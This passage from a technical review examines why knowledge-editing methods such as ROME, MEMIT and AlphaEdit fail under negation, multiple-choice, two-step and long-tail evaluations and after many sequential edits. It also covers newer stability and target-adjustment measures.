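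The negation test can show that editing is at fault only if the unedited model is tested too. If the unedited model completes "The mother tongue of [a known French speaker] is not" with "French", the problem isn't specific to edited facts. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that unedited models also misjudge negated statements. These results therefore don't establish the shortcut explanation, though it is plausible.

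Liu and colleagues also asked models to judge the edited statement as true or false. After MEMIT edits on the CounterFact version, Llama completed 98.2% of prompts with the new answer but accepted only 64.6% of the statements as true. Qwen's figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The acceptance rates exclude statements that the model accepted both before and after editing. The drop fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different formats rely on partly different components, although judging a statement also requires the model to compare two answers.

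### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a choice between its old answer and the edited one. They compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit and UltraEdit, two newer methods that convert edit requests into weight changes.

| Model | Gives the new answer freely | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
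| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit greatly improved the model's free answers but had little effect when it chose between options, a pattern that Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. AlphaEdit did equally well on both, so not every edit fails when the format changes. A possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that AlphaEdit changes the representation at the subject's name, which appears in both formats, while the other two mainly affect how the model produces an answer.

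### Two-step questions

He and colleagues edited GPT-J and asked it questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The answer should become France if the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, and Spain if the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The table shows how accuracy on such questions depends on which step the edit changes and which layers receive it.

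| Layers edited | First step edited | Second step edited | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

An edit to the first step has to take effect early enough for later layers to look up the Eiffel Tower's country. An edit to the second step has to be in a layer that runs after the model has identified the Burj Khalifa. The question doesn't name that building, so the model's internal representation of it may also differ from the key that ROME took from the written name.

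Placing copies in six layers raised average accuracy to 31.6%, from 16.1% with layer 5 alone. The whole gain came from edits to the second step. But the edits lost specificity, and the fluency score fell from 620.9 to 289.8.

Overfitting also contributes to failures. After first-step edits, the model sometimes gave the first-step answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead of the final answer, "France". When He and colleagues excluded the first-step answer, more of the final answers were correct. They calculated that it had replaced 3.2% of the otherwise correct answers before editing, 29.8% after an edit to layer 5, and 55.8% after edits to six layers. So failures depend on both the position of the lookup and the strength of the edit.

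### Rare facts and popular facts

CounterFact averages can also hide differences between common and rare facts. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, grouped medical facts from 21 relations by how many research documents mention both the subject and the answer. On the original prompts, ROME succeeded for 98.0% of facts with fewer than 10 such documents and 98.7% of those with at least 1,000. On reworded prompts, the rates were 68.4% and 72.5%.

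The most common group has only 210 facts, but the next group has 1,103 and scores almost the same on rewordings, so the difference is probably real, though small. Yi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with rare facts to questions with several correct answers. Whether a question has several correct answers depends on the relation as well as on popularity, so editing results need a breakdown by both.

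*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds that updates involving popular answers spread more errors to other knowledge. It measures popularity by links to the answer. It mainly tests one form of fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to methods such as ROME.

### Damage from many edits

Some failures have little to do with how a model recalls a particular fact. Yang and colleagues tested ROME on QAEdit with Llama-3-8B. When they applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, the success rate under realistic evaluation was 69.1%. After 1,000 edits in a row, it was 0.1%, and the score on unrelated questions was zero. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

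Newer methods reduce this damage without eliminating it. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reversing an edit can also fail to restore the model's earlier behavior. Gu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 answers, replace them and then restore them. The model chose the inserted answers 79.4% of the time after they were first inserted, but 56.8% of the time after they were restored.

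This makes the negation results harder to interpret, because Liu, Xu and colleagues tested models after 2,000 edits. Repeating the test after a single edit would separate the effect of one edit from the damage that builds up over many.

### How developers have responded

Some developers have adopted harder tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), citing Yang and colleagues, treats answers that the model generates from its own earlier tokens as a core measure. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) checks for responses that assert the new fact, then contradict it and never return to it. A test that stops after the first few tokens would miss the contradiction.

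Others check for side effects beyond a fixed list of prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. They then compare the model's final vector $h$ before and after the edit:

$$\text{stability} = \cos(h_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{after}})$$

AlphaEdit's edits to GPT-2 XL scored 99.6% for efficacy on CounterFact but only 67.7 out of 100 for stability. Adding a penalty for changes on noisy prompts raised stability to 69.5. In LLaMA3-8B, the penalty raised CounterFact specificity from 77.2% to 80.0% but lowered generalization from 91.8% to 90.4%.

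Perfect stability isn't necessarily desirable, because when the noise is slight, the prompt is still about the edited fact and the final vector should change. The measure covers many more inputs than CounterFact does, but it can't distinguish successful generalization from an unwanted side effect.

Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, address a different problem, which is that the same settings can suit one fact and not another. In their simplified analysis, an edit achieves only a share $\beta$ of the planned change in an MLP's output:

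$$\beta = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the fact's key interacts with the constraints that protect other knowledge. The model gets half the planned change when $\rho$ is 1 and 90% when it is 9. On zsRE, the 95th-percentile value of $\rho$ was 48.9 times the 5th-percentile value, compared with only four to five times on CounterFact. Settings that work across CounterFact may therefore work less well on a more varied set of facts. MetaKE adjusts the target for each edit to account for this variation in $\rho$.

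Another option is to train on varied phrasings, which experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest could help with formats. Models that had learned some facts in several forms could retrieve new facts in more of those forms. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination* used AlphaEdit to insert negated facts, but this improved performance on negated text only slightly.

Broader datasets can help too. *UniEdit* (2025) has 311,000 entries from many domains and reduces the imbalance between common and rare terms. To find out which failures come from variation in recall, researchers could edit one fact at a time and compare results by relation, word order and format. They would also need to ask the same kinds of question about facts that the unedited model already knows.
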